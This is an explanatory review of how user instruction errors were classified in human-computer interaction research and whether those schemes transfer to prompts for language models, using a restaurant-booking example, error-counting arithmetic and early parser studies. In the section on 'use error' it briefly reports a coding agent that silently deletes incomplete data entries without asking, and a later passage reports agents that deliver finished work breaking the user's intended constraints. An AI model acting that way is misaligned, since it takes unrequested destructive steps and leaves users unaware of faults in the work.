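# User instruction errors: classifications from human-computer interaction and whether they transfer to prompting language models

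## What counts as an error in an instruction to a computer?

People tell computers what to do by typing commands, filling in forms, speaking to voice assistants and, more recently, writing prompts. A prompt is a request in ordinary language to a large language model, which answers with text or, if other software gives it tools, with actions. Many requests leave out a detail, use a phrase that can mean two things, contain a factual mistake, set conflicting conditions, or ask for something the system cannot do. An *instruction error* is a property of a request that makes the intended result unlikely or impossible unless the system guesses what was meant, asks the user, or corrects the request.

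Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems, have classified users' instruction errors since the 1970s, first for command and office software and later for natural-language and voice interfaces. Researchers who study language models are now classifying these errors again, partly under new names. It is hard even to ask whether the older classifications hold for prompts without first defining each type of error and how to count it.

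### Intention, request, interpretation, world

Suppose that on Monday 7 December 2026 Ana asks an automated assistant to book dinner. She wants a table for four at a restaurant called Bella Roma at 7 pm that Friday, and the table has to be reachable without stairs because one guest uses a wheelchair. Each type of instruction error is a mismatch between two of four things: what Ana wants, what she writes, what the assistant takes her words to mean, and what is true or possible in the world, including what the assistant can do. All four match if she writes "Book a table for four, reachable without stairs, at Bella Roma at 7 pm on Friday 11 December", the assistant reads it that way, and the restaurant has such a table free.

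| Type | Ana's change to the full request | Mismatch | Who can spot it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | Drops "reachable without stairs" | Her words omit something she wants | Someone who knows about the wheelchair |
| Ambiguous | Writes "next Friday" for the date | Her words fit two interpretations, 11 and 18 December | Any careful reader |
| Incorrect (intention) | Writes "five" for "four" | Her words differ from what she wants | Someone who knows the party |
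| Incorrect (fact) | Adds "on the roof terrace" | The restaurant has no roof terrace | Someone who knows the restaurant |
| Contradictory | Adds "we must leave by 6.30 pm that evening" | No possible booking satisfies her words | Any careful reader |
| Out-of-capability | Adds "pay the deposit from my bank account" | The assistant has no access to her bank | Someone who knows the assistant |

A request is *underspecified* when it leaves out something the user cares about, so that a result can match the words and still be one the user would reject. A table up a flight of stairs satisfies every word of Ana's shortened request. The definition covers only what the user cares about because no request states everything. Ana does not mention chairs either. An *ambiguous* request has two or more readings that call for different results. An *incorrect* request states something that does not match the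 facts or the user's own intention. Writing "five" for "four" may be a slip, in which a person has the right plan but carries it out wrongly. The roof terrace is a *false presupposition*, something untrue that the request assumes but does not assert. A *contradictory* request contains requirements that no result can satisfy together, and an *out-of-capability* request asks for something the system has no means of doing.

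Researchers define "underspecified" and "ambiguous" differently. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, a method for removing information from test tasks, call a request ambiguous if it has several valid readings, each with its own complete answer, and underspecified if it lacks information without which nobody can solve the task. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, define underspecification as the omission of essential requirements, which leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) counts words with several possible meanings or referents as one kind of underspecification, so Ana's "next Friday" would be underspecified by that definition but ambiguous by the one in *LHAW*. Two studies can therefore report different amounts of "underspecification" in the same requests.

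Several of these types also depend on context, not only on wording. Ana's request to pay the deposit is faulty only because this assistant cannot access her bank; a human secretary with her card could pay it. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) similarly notes that a query may be underspecified in one context and well specified in another. The short request is enough if the assistant already has a note about the wheelchair.

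Users do not always know what they want before they write, which makes it harder to define an error. In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) distinguish between the user's goal, the intention (a more concrete plan for reaching that goal) and the prompt. Their example is "Write a toast for Taylor". A fuller version asks for a heartwarming five-minute toast for a best friend's retirement party, with a humorous twist and a wish for good golf. Someone who types the short version may have left those details out, or may not have thought of them yet. They argue that research on conventional software mostly took the intention as given because buttons and menus had already tied intentions to actions. With an open text box, it is less safe to assume that the user has a finished intention for the request to match.

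### Errors that the text does not show

A reader can tell from the text alone that a party cannot arrive at 7 pm and leave by 6.30 pm the same evening, but not that Ana has a guest in a wheelchair. This difference matters for what follows because most studies of faulty requests rely almost entirely on the text.

Pu and colleagues ran into the problem while building test tasks. They cut pieces of information out of complete tasks, ran AI agents (models that carry out multi-step work with tools) several times on each shortened version, and compared the end states. They called a gap "benign" if the agents reliably filled it correctly, "divergent" if the outcomes varied with some successes, and "outcome-critical" if the agents always failed. Some cuts fitted none of these categories. For example, removing the age range from "find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves "find all users", which is a complete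 request for something else. Pu and colleagues discarded such cases as new tasks, which is sensible when testing whether agents notice gaps, because the new request has no gap to notice. But a real user who forgets the age range writes the same sentence, and the omission does as much harm as any other.

Even the writer can miss an omission. Yang and colleagues describe a developer who writes a long prompt for a travel-advice service, covering its task and tone, but never mentions visa rules. The gap has no effect until a customer plans a trip abroad. Google PAIR's *Errors + Graceful Failure*, a chapter of design guidance for AI products, uses the term "background errors" for the extreme case, in which something goes wrong and neither the user nor the system detects it. User feedback will rarely reveal these errors, so any count that relies on complaints or corrections will be too low.

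### "User error" or "use error"?

Computer support staff commonly call these faults "user errors", which implies that the user should have done better. Google PAIR observes that designers typically define user errors from their own point of view, while users who have the same trouble blame the designer for an inflexible product.

The design researcher Donald Norman used the 1988 loss of Phobos 1, a Soviet spacecraft bound for Mars, to argue against the term. A ground controller left one letter out of a series of commands. The faulty code triggered a test sequence meant only for use on the ground, and the craft went into a tumble from which it never recovered. If electrical noise had corrupted the signal, Norman argued, engineers would have blamed the designers for failing to protect against it. He thought designers should also plan for human errors, since these are at least as predictable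 as noise. In *Human Error?*, an essay prompted by a ferry crash, he accepted that human error causes accidents but held that in most cases bad equipment or procedures had caused the error.

Medical engineering adopted the term "use error" to reflect this argument. In 1995 William Hyman published "The Issue Is 'Use,' Not 'User,' Error" in a trade journal for device makers, and John Bethune, then its editor, credits the article with introducing the term. Pelayo, Marcilly and Bellandi (2021), in *Human factors engineering for medical devices*, recall the case of a Canadian patient who died after a nurse programmed an infusion pump to deliver a drug over four hours instead of four days. They report that European regulation has since replaced "user error" with "use error" to acknowledge that the design and the working conditions may have produced the action. The US Food and Drug Administration's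 guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) defines use error narrowly as an action or omission that differs from what the manufacturer expected and leads to a result the user did not expect. Device failure must not be the sole cause, and the result must cause harm or be capable of causing it.

Applied to language models, the argument points to two failings in the system. The first is not asking for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely ask a clarifying question when asked to answer it. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding agents, describes a "silent failure" in which an agent told to "clean up" data assumes this means deleting incomplete entries and writes the code without asking. The second failing is hiding the system's limits. *Never the Number*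 (2026) argues that when follow-up questions stop making progress, the user is probably asking for something outside the system's range, and the system should then state what it can answer so that users don't have to discover its limits through wrong answers.

There is also a case for holding users partly responsible. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), a participant complained that the coding assistant Cursor "just takes your command as law", but participants also admitted that they struggled to articulate what they needed. Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) often held the human responsible for understanding what an AI can and cannot do. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard *Medical devices* (2020) accepts that manufacturers can control only some forms of incorrect use. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) assigns responsibility to developers, users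 and the institutions that let unchecked outputs into their work, but does not claim that they share it equally.

The medical analogy is limited because the FDA's definition requires a manufacturer with a definite idea of correct use, as with an infusion pump, and a text box that accepts anything has no such correct use. Ana's assistant could reasonably ask about access needs, but it could also ask about allergies, budget, noise and parking, and each question would take up her time. Whether the system is at fault for not asking a question depends on how likely the answer is to matter. The term "instruction error" describes how a request relates to the user's intention and the world, without assigning fault, so someone can call a request underspecified and still think the system should have asked.

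### Counting errors

The *error rate* is the share of all requests in a sample that are faulty. The *error distribution* is the share of each error type among the faulty requests. Either can change without the other changing, and they are easy to confuse.

Suppose Ana's assistant receives 1,000 requests, of which 200 are faulty: 120 underspecified, 40 ambiguous, 20 incorrect, 5 contradictory and 15 out-of-capability. The error rate is 20%, and incorrect requests make up 10% of the faulty requests. The designers then add a calendar and a question about access needs. Underspecified requests fall to 20, ambiguous ones fall to zero, and the other counts stay the same. The error rate drops to 6%, but incorrect requests now make up a third of the faulty requests, even though users get facts wrong as often as before.

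A study that collects only faulty requests can report the distribution of faults but not an error rate. When researchers write the faults themselves, they also choose the distribution. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains six faulty versions of each of 48 tasks, with ambiguous or missing information about the goal, the context or the constraints. Each kind of fault therefore makes up one sixth of the 288 faulty requests, regardless of how common it is among real users.

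A request can also have several faults. "Book the roof terrace at Bella Roma next Friday" is ambiguous, contains a false presupposition and doesn't mention the wheelchair. If a scheme allows only one label per request, it needs a rule for which fault to record, and that rule affects the distribution. If it allows several, the percentages depend on whether they are calculated over requests or labels. Suppose 50 of the 200 faulty requests above get a second label other than "underspecified". The 120 underspecified requests are then 60% of the requests but 48% of the 250 labels.

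All these figures presuppose that different people would assign the same labels. *Inter-annotator agreement* measures how often they do, and researchers usually correct it for chance, because two people who both favour a common label will often coincide without thinking alike. For two annotators a standard correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random in their own usual proportions. For example, two annotators, A and B, might sort 100 faulty requests.

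| | B: underspecified | B: ambiguous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: underspecified | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A: ambiguous | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 80 of the 100 requests, so pₒ = 0.80. By chance, both would choose "underspecified" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of cases and "ambiguous" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so pₑ = 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If each annotator had used the two labels equally often and they had still agreed on 80 requests, pₑ would be 0.50 and kappa 0.60. The same raw agreement can therefore look poor or fairly good depending on how unevenly the sample is split between the labels, which makes kappas from different datasets hard to compare.

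Annotators can also reach a high kappa with wrong labels. Two annotators who see only Ana's shortened request will both mark it as complete, even though it is incomplete.

### Three senses of "transfer"

When someone claims that an older classification "applies" to prompting, the claim can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

*Transfer of categories* means that error types from human-computer interaction can also be used to classify errors in prompts. It would be supported if independent annotators could assign faulty prompts to those types with decent agreement and leave few unclassified.

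*Transfer of proportions* means that the error distribution is similar. The proportions could differ even if the same categories apply. For example, a command language that requires a date will receive few undated requests, but a chat window doesn't require one.

*Transfer of consequences* means that an error of a given type does the same sort of damage. One missing letter caused the loss of Phobos 1, whereas a language model will usually understand a misspelled word. Omissions can do more harm with a model, because a form rejects an empty field and a model may fill it with a guess, though the guess is often good. Yang and colleagues tested three models from 2024 and early 2025 on requirements that the prompt left out, and in 41.1% of cases the models met them at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning travellers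 about the weather.

Different kinds of fault also have different consequences. Huang and colleagues ran five models in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and its use of tools) and compared each faulty request with its complete version. Unclear goals reduced the share of finished tasks by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear context mainly increased token use, by about 66,600 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per run. Unclear constraints reduced the share of finished tasks by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the intended rules fell by 73 points. Some of the loss from unclear goals reflects sensible behaviour, because it includes agents that stopped to ask a question and the test supplied no replies. The constraint result is more worrying for a user, who receives finished work and may have no sign that anything went wrong.

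The FDA tells device makers to decide which use errors to prevent through design based on the severity of the possible harm rather than how often the errors occur, partly because the probability of a use error is hard to determine.

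## How did early human-computer interaction research classify user errors?

Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s mostly classified errors by cause, meaning what had gone wrong in the person between wanting a result and acting to get it. The types of error in Ana's dinner request come instead from comparing her words with what she wants and with the world. The best-known early schemes come from Norman, the British psychologist James Reason and the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. None of these schemes dealt only with computers, and their evidence included tea-making, aircraft controls and nuclear power stations. Researchers in human-computer interaction then applied the categories to commands and keystrokes.

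### Norman's slips

In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) looked for slips, or unintended actions, in about 1,000 incidents. Of these, 200 came from his own collection and the rest from sources such as Reason's studies and research on pilot error. He excluded errors in choosing goals, making decisions and solving problems. In 1983, he defined an error as a *mistake* rather than a slip if the intention itself was inappropriate.

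Norman explained slips with a theory of skilled action. A person forms an intention, such as driving home, and this activates a set of schemas (organised units of memory) for the component actions. Each schema runs largely by itself once it is active enough and its triggering conditions are met. Norman's example is a trip to the fish shop by a route almost the same as his route home. If the schema for the turn-off is too weak when he reaches the junction, he follows the familiar route home and arrives without any fish. On this theory, slips can occur when the person forms the intention, when schemas gain or lose activation, or when schemas are triggered.

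Many of his examples involve computers. A *mode error* happens when someone misjudges the situation and does what would have been right in a different one. The name comes from text editors that had separate modes for entering text and giving commands. In one experimental editor, typing the word "edit" into a manuscript while the system was in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and left no way to undo the damage. A *capture error* happens when a well-practised sequence takes over from a similar but less familiar one. One person who had recently been playing cards was counting pages at a copying machine and followed 10 with "Jack, Queen, King."

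In a *description error*, a person specifies the intended act too loosely, so a similar act also fits. For example, someone puts the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup with the same size opening, or means to press the large bar at the top of the keyboard but presses the one at the bottom. Norman describes the cause as an "ambiguous or incomplete specification of the intention". This ambiguity is in the person's mind rather than in the request, so someone who presses the space bar instead of the tab key has still given the computer a definite instruction.

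Other slips fit none of these. Several students wanted to stop a program. Pressing the "break" key would have stopped it and made a % sign appear on the screen, but they typed the % sign instead, which did nothing. Another user thought of typing the character that deletes a line, carried on as if they had typed it, and got an error message.

Sorting errors this way is useful in practice because different causes need different remedies. Norman (1983), in *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, used the classes of slip to derive advice for designers. *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*, a list of published guidelines, summarises the advice as better feedback about the state of the system for mode errors, command sequences that do not overlap for capture errors, and reminders for lost activation.

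### Lapses, rules and knowledge

Reason separated failures of memory from other failures of execution. In his 1990 definitions, reproduced in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, slips and lapses are failures to carry out or store a sequence of actions, whether or not the plan was good. Mistakes come from faulty judgement in choosing an objective or the means to reach it. A later chapter by Reason, *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, classifies errors by whether the person intended to act and, if so, whether the actions went as planned. If they did not, the error is a slip or a lapse. If they did but failed to bring the desired result, it is probably a mistake.

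Rasmussen's scheme describes how people control their actions and covers errors only indirectly. At the *skill-based* level, people perform practised actions without conscious attention. At the *rule-based* level, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule or procedure, which they can usually put into words. At the *knowledge-based* level, no rule is available, so the person must set an explicit goal and work out a plan, by trial and error or by reasoning about how the system behaves. The boundary between the skill-based and rule-based levels is blurred, because the level at which someone performs a task depends on their training and attention.

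Reason (1990), in *Performance levels and error types*, combined the two schemes. He argued that dividing errors into slips and mistakes was too coarse, because there are at least two kinds of mistakes. He therefore distinguished skill-based slips and lapses, rule-based mistakes and knowledge-based mistakes. His later chapter illustrates these with medication errors. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 makes a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has a lapse. A physician who applies the wrong formula when adjusting an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease makes a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who doesn't know that kidney disease requires an adjustment makes a knowledge-based mistake.

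### One command, five causes

Suppose a clerk in 1988 types `del *.txt`, which deletes every text file in the current folder, including a report she needs. At least five different sequences of events could have led her to type this command.

| What happened | Norman | Reason | Rasmussen's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| She meant `*.tmp`, for temporary files, but types `*.txt` all day long | Slip (capture error) | Slip | Skill |
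| She took the reports folder for the scratch folder | Slip (mode error) | Slip | Skill |
| She planned to copy the report to a disk first, but the phone rang and she forgot | Slip (skipped step) | Lapse | Skill |
| She followed the office rule of clearing text files after the Friday backup, but this week the backup had failed | Mistake | Rule-based mistake | Rule |
| She was new to the machine and reasoned that `del` would only clear the list from the screen | Mistake | Knowledge-based mistake | Knowledge |

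A record of her keystrokes would be identical in all five cases. The remedies would not be. A prominent display of the folder's name would help the clerk who was in the wrong folder, and would do nothing for the one who misunderstood `del`. (An undo command would help all of them, which may be the best argument for undo commands.)

The wrong-folder case is also harder to label than the table suggests, and two careful raters who knew everything about it could still disagree. The user typed exactly what she meant to, so it could count as a mistake under Reason's questions. But Norman counts such cases as slips because the person has misread the situation, and Reason's later chapter also lists misidentified objects and signals as slips.

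### What an observer has to know

Rasmussen worked on a system for reporting incidents at nuclear plants. In *Classification system for reporting events involving human malfunctions* (1981), he, Pedersen and colleagues separated what visibly went wrong from the mental failure behind it. Plant staff could record the visible error, such as an omitted act, bad timing or an act on the wrong thing, by ticking boxes on a printed form. They thought specialists would have to analyse the event, and probably interview people at the plant, to find out whether the operator had failed to detect something, decided badly or forgotten a step.

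Massaiu (2006), in *Human error and models of behaviour*, a report from a Norwegian research institute, argues that errors cannot be classified by their psychological cause without knowing the person's purpose. If someone fails to reach a goal, the cause could be a bad plan (a mistake), a good plan badly executed (a slip) or a deliberate decision to break the rules (a violation). Massaiu also finds the standard definitions unclear about what "intention" means. When Norman defines a slip, the intention is the specific act, such as pressing a certain button. When he defines a mistake, it has to be the whole plan, because a person whose overall aim is wrong might be a saboteur rather than someone making a mistake. Reason's definition of error refers to an "intended outcome" but doesn't specify whose intention counts. If only the actor's does, an error exists only when the actor thinks so.

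This criticism is fair, and it matters most for complicated tasks with goals inside other goals. The clerk who cleared the folder after the failed backup intended to delete the text files, and did, but she also intended to keep the report. Whether her action matched her intention depends on which intention the rater considers.

Norman acknowledged that slips were hard to classify. For his own collection, he used only slips that the person or an onlooker had written down immediately, if possible with a note of what the person had been thinking. He did not have such records for all the incidents he borrowed from other sources. Even with such records, he thought that most slips had several causes. For example, one man picked up his ringing office phone and bellowed "Come in" at it. Norman classified this as a mode error, but added that loose specification seemed to be involved and that it could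 also be a capture error.

Omissions are the hardest errors to diagnose. Reason's later chapter lists four points at which a person can leave something out. They may never consider it while planning, forget it before the time comes, skip it while acting, or fail to notice the omission when checking. Reason predicts from this that omissions will be the most common type of error, and reports that they are. An onlooker cannot tell which of the four happened. Norman observed that if the person has forgotten the intention as well as the action, little would alert anyone to the error.

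In *Developing of a qualitative classification method for usability errors after Rasmussen*, Haar (2013) found that most earlier studies that sorted usability problems into Rasmussen's three levels did not specifically describe how they did it. Haar wrote a decision procedure and tested it by having three raters classify the same problems. Because such a procedure was still missing thirty years after Rasmussen published the levels, any older figure for the share of "knowledge-based" errors among computer users may be unreliable.

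### Errors in German offices

The most substantial evidence about ordinary computer work from this period comes from a group of German psychologists who went into offices and watched. Zapf, Brodbeck, Frese, Peters and Prümper published their classification in 1992. It has four main classes:

- *Functionality problems*: the program cannot do what the task requires.
- *Usability problems*: the program can do it, but user and program do not fit together, for instance because the user doesn't know the command.
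- *Interaction problems*: the trouble lies between people, as when a colleague has moved a shared file.
- *Inefficiency*: the user gets the right result by a detour.

The causal categories reappear inside the usability class, where a *knowledge error* comes from not knowing how the program works. The other classes have no real counterpart in Norman or Reason, since a missing function is not a fault in anyone's thinking. Inefficiency is not an instruction error in the sense used here either, because the user still gets what they wanted.

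Brodbeck, Zapf and colleagues (1993), in *Error handling in office work with computers*, studied 198 clerical employees in 11 companies and seven small firms. They analyzed 1,155 observed errors that two independent re-raters had placed in the same category. The employees spent about 10% of their computer time dealing with errors. Their tasks were largely routine, yet for more than 11% of the errors they turned to a colleague, an advisory service, a manual, or the program's own help and menus. People who spent more time handling errors also showed more signs of emotional strain, though it is unclear from this correlation which came first.

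Restricting the analysis to errors on which the re-raters agreed makes the labels more trustworthy, but it can also change the proportion of each error type. Suppose observers record 600 typing errors and 400 knowledge errors. The raters agree on 95% of the typing errors, which are easy to recognise, but on only 70% of the knowledge errors, because it is often unclear whether the user didn't know the command or had just forgotten it. The filtered sample then contains 570 typing errors and 280 knowledge errors, so the share of knowledge errors falls from 40% to 33%. If Norman was right that most slips have several causes, the filter will also tend to remove the mixed cases, making the categories look cleaner than they are. The 1,155 errors are good evidence that raters can apply the scheme to many real incidents, but weaker evidence of how common each type was in those offices.

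### Experts and novices

In *Some surprising differences between novice and expert errors in computerized office work*, Prümper, Zapf and colleagues (1992) reported on their observations of 174 clerical workers from 12 companies. Experts made no fewer errors than novices overall. They made fewer knowledge errors, but not fewer errors of other kinds, and they spent less time handling their errors.

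The result depends somewhat on what "expert" means. Prümper and colleagues measured expertise by how long a person had worked with computers, how many programs they knew, and how many hours a day they spent at the computer, and the three measures gave different results. This is plausible, because someone who has used one program for ten years and someone who switches between six have different kinds of experience.

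Reason's theory makes the finding less surprising than the paper's title suggests. Slips occur mainly in practised, automatic work, and in his later chapter he calls absent-mindedness "the penalty we pay for being skilled". He estimates that about 40% of absent-minded slips are intrusions of a strong habit, and beginners have few keyboard habits. Training should therefore remove errors caused by ignorance but leave slips, or even add some. The office data fit this account but don't prove it.

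Another possible explanation is that experts probably work faster and give more commands per hour, so an expert and a novice who make the same number of errors may have quite different error rates per command. Calculating an error rate requires counting the opportunities for error, and Rasmussen and colleagues had warned a decade earlier that these are hard to count when the errors have outside causes.

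### What the causal schemes leave out

None of these classifications was designed to describe what a request contains. In the terms used for Ana's request, a "knowledge error" can be an incorrect instruction (a clerk names a folder that does not exist), an underspecified one (she leaves out a page range because she thinks the program will assume it) or a contradictory one (she asks for two settings that exclude each other).

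Conversely, one fault in a request can have any of several causes. The assistant receives the same words whether Ana left out "reachable without stairs" because she forgot it while typing, which is a lapse, or because she assumed that every restaurant has a ramp, which is a mistake.

This gap mattered little with command software. A command such as `del` accepts little besides a file name, so users had few ways to be vague or contradict themselves, and the interesting question was why they had typed the wrong thing. Reason's use of "under-specification" reflects this interest in causes. His later chapter names it as the principle behind nearly all human error, meaning that a mental process lacks something it needs, through inattention, forgetting or missing knowledge, and the mind falls back on the most familiar response in that setting. A person's thinking can be under-specified in this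 sense even when the command they type is complete. Once people could speak or type requests in their own words, the content of those requests needed categories too, and Oulasvirta and colleagues were among those who adapted the older schemes to spoken commands.

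## How were faulty requests to natural-language and voice interfaces classified?

By the late 1970s, several research groups had programs that answered typed English questions, usually about the contents of a database. Each program had a parser, which worked out the grammar of a sentence and turned it into something the computer could carry out. When the parser could not handle a sentence, the user saw an error message. Researchers could therefore find faulty requests easily by collecting the sentences the parser had rejected, and they could sort these without investigating what had caused the users' mistakes.

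### What the parser rejected

Thompson reported on 21 sessions in *Linguistic Analysis of Natural Language Communication with Computers* (1980). In these sessions people, mostly students at the California Institute of Technology, planned the loading of US Navy ships by questioning a database. They typed 1,615 messages, and the parser accepted 1,093. Of the other 522, Thompson set aside 30 false starts and 46 remarks such as "you lie" and "there must be a better way", and classified the remaining 446 (28% of all messages) as errors.

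| Category | Errors | Share | Example or cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 161 | 36% | "Is the Mobile a big ship?" (the dictionary lacked "big") |
| Punctuation | 72 | 16% | No space after a comma |
| Syntax | 62 | 14% | "What is known?" |
| Spelling | 61 | 14% | "heigth" |
| Transmission | 32 | 7% | A fault in the terminal or phone line |
| Definition format | 30 | 7% | A failed attempt to define an abbreviation |
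| Lack of response | 16 | 4% | The user ignored a question from the program |
| Bug | 12 | 3% | A fault in the program |

About a tenth of these errors, the transmission faults and bugs, were not caused by the user. The other categories record where the parser stopped, which is not necessarily where the problem was. If the dictionary had contained "big", someone would still have had to decide how long or heavy a big ship is. Thompson mentions a similar case, "On what decks of the Alamo may cargo be stowed?" The program's vocabulary lacked "stow" and "may", and it could not have handled the grammar either.

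The results also depend on what is counted as one error. One user took 14 messages to look up some properties of sandbags, lubricating oil and a few other items. The parser rejected ten of the messages, mostly over missing spaces, a missing "and", or a full stop where it required a question mark. The program answered each failure with the same "Input error, please re-enter request", so the user had to guess what to change. A more helpful message after the first failure might have prevented several of the other nine. The share of punctuation errors therefore depends partly on how unhelpful the program's error messages were.

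The method also misses faults in requests that the parser accepts. Another user asked for the minimum clearance of each deck, and the program replied that the answer ran to 224 lines. The user then repeated the request, adding "of the Alamo", the name of the ship. The first request was underspecified, but it counts as a success under Thompson's method. If someone had typed "length" when they meant "width", the program would have correctly answered the wrong question, and that would also have counted as a success.

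*Questioning the Need for Parsing Ill-formed Inputs* (Fineman, 1983) reports a very different figure. Fifteen people spoke more than 1,600 commands to a simulated office system, and only ten commands, about 0.6%, failed because they were ungrammatical. Fineman was replying to Eastman and McLean, who had drawn attention in 1981 to the need to parse ill-formed input. Because so few commands failed this way, Fineman's group practically stopped working on the problem.

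That conclusion seems too strong. The participants had a tutorial, spoke slowly, began every command with an imperative verb and chose their words from a list of about 50. Fineman accepted that these rules may have kept the sentences simple. The rules also gave participants few chances to make errors, and the ten failures cover only grammar, not words outside the list. The experiment shows that people can keep to a narrow form of English for an hour while solving problems, but it provides little evidence of how they would speak without these rules.

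### Faulty by whose standard?

Sondheimer and Weischedel's *A Rule-Based Approach to Ill-Formed Input* (1980) distinguishes between absolutely and relatively ill-formed requests, which Thompson's table does not. A request is *absolutely* ill-formed if a typical listener would have to interpret it in some abnormal way to get the message, as with misspellings and pronouns with no clear reference. A request is *relatively* ill-formed if a particular program can't process it, however good the English. "Heigth" is absolutely ill-formed, while "big" is only relatively ill-formed. Relatively ill-formed requests include "overshoot", in which the user asks for information or functions that the system doesn't have. Ana's request to pay the deposit from her bank account would be overshoot.

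They proposed that a program should treat every input as well-formed until it breaks a rule, and then apply a second set of rules that describe typical errors. For example, "The boy run fast" fails the test that subject and verb agree. A rule for that error drops the test, and the program continues without determining whether the user meant one boy or several. Correct sentences therefore need no extra processing. But the program never looks for errors in a request that breaks no rule, so the question about every deck would pass again.

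Carbonell and Hayes, in *Recovery Strategies for Parsing Extragrammatical Language* (1983), went further and made the whole definition relative. They called an input "extragrammatical" if it caused a particular system difficulty, whatever an ideal speaker of English would think of it. Their classification has three levels:

- *Lexical*: unknown words, misspellings, and words that the user has run together or split.
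- *Sentential*: missing or superfluous words, unusual word order, failures of agreement, and combinations that make no sense in the domain, such as "a floating head tape drive".
- *Dialogue*: fragments that make sense only in context, such as "Speed?" after a question about the price of some disks.

These classes were designed to help a program recover, so two omissions can fall in the same class and have very different effects. For example, if a user leaves "ported" out of "Add two fixed head dual ported disks to my order", the meaning is still clear, because the number of ports is the only thing about a disk that can be dual. If the user leaves out "dual" instead, the request is underspecified, because all the disks have ports and the program cannot tell which ones to order.

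Carbonell and Hayes also call misspelling the most common problem for natural-language interfaces, but in Thompson's sessions unknown words outnumbered misspellings by more than two to one. Each claim could be true of a different system, because the number of unknown words depends on how many words the designers put in the dictionary.

### The vocabulary problem

Designers cannot easily predict which words people will use. In 1987 George Furnas, Thomas Landauer, Louis Gomez and Susan Dumais named this the vocabulary problem. They collected the words that people spontaneously chose for things in five areas, including text editing and recipes, and found that the probability of two people favouring the same word was below 0.2 in every area. They estimated that if a designer picks one name for each command, newcomers who type the first word that comes to mind will fail 80 to 90% of the time in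 many common situations. To fix this, they proposed letting the system accept a very large number of synonyms.

In Thompson's transcripts, the system offered no synonyms and did not identify the word that caused an error. One user asked four questions about a ship's hatches, and each produced an error message because "hatch" was not in the dictionary. The user kept changing the grammar and never tried another noun. Another user misspelled "height" and also began by rearranging the sentence. Thompson called this habit "mistrust of syntax". One vocabulary error can therefore lead to several more rejected messages without any new mistake by the user.

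### Questions with an empty answer

A parser can accept a question that rests on a wrong belief. Kaplan's *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978) illustrates this with an imaginary exchange about a university course called CIS500. The user asks which students got an F in CIS500 in spring 1977, and the system returns an empty list. The user then asks whether anyone failed and how many people passed, and the system answers "no" and "zero". The user learns that the course did not run that term only by asking about it in a fourth question. All four answers were correct, but the first three were misleading. Kaplan called this behaviour "stonewalling".

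Kaplan separated two ways in which a question can carry a belief. Every direct answer to "What day does John go to his weekly piano lesson?" implies that John takes weekly lessons. That is a *presupposition* in the strict sense. "Did Sandy pass the prelims?" is different, because "yes" implies that Sandy took the exams but "no" does not. Kaplan used *presumption* for a belief that all the direct answers imply, with at most one exception. (The term "false presupposition", as used for Ana's roof terrace, covers both.)

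The exception makes a wrong presumption hard to notice. If Sandy never took the exams, "no" is a true answer, and the database can return it without an error. But a person who knew that Sandy hadn't taken them would have had no reason to ask, so the question reveals a belief that Sandy did. A bare "no" seems to confirm that belief, while a cooperative person would correct it.

Kaplan's program, CO-OP, did this with very little knowledge of the world. It treated "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" as a chain of four sets: students, Fs, courses and linguistics. Each connected part of the chain corresponds to something the user presumes exists, such as linguistics courses or students who got Fs. If the full question returned an empty answer, the program ran the nine smaller parts (four single sets, three pairs and two groups of three) as separate questions. If the database contained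 no linguistics courses, the program replied "I don't know of any linguistics courses" rather than "None".

The program could safely skip the check when the answer was not empty, because if even one student got an F in a linguistics course, every smaller part of the question also had at least one entry. But the method catches only mistaken beliefs that the wording of the question reveals and the database can test. If the user wanted spring 1978 but typed 1977, and the course ran in both years, the program would return the wrong students without warning. The check also depends on the quality of the data, since a course that nobody has entered looks the same as one that never ran.

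### Misconceptions

From an empty answer, a system can detect that a user's belief is wrong, but not why the user holds it. In *Correcting Object-Related Misconceptions* (1984), McCoy tried to work out the reason as well. In McCoy's example, a user asks for all destroyers with a mast height above 190, but the destroyers in the database have masts between 85 and 90. A helpful expert would give the true range and ask whether the user was thinking of aircraft carriers.

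McCoy classified misconceptions by the part of the system's knowledge that they contradict. The user may put an object in the wrong class, such as taking a whale for a fish, or give it a property it lacks, such as gills. Each group then divides by the probable source of the confusion:

| Misconception | Probable source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | The object shares features with the wrong class | A whale is a fish, because it has fins and lives in water |
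| Wrong class | The object resembles a member of the wrong class | A tomato is a vegetable, because it grows beside the lettuce |
| Wrong property | Confusion with another object | Instant access to a money market certificate, which is true of a money market fund |
| Wrong property | Confusion with another property | A whale has gills, when it breathes through lungs |

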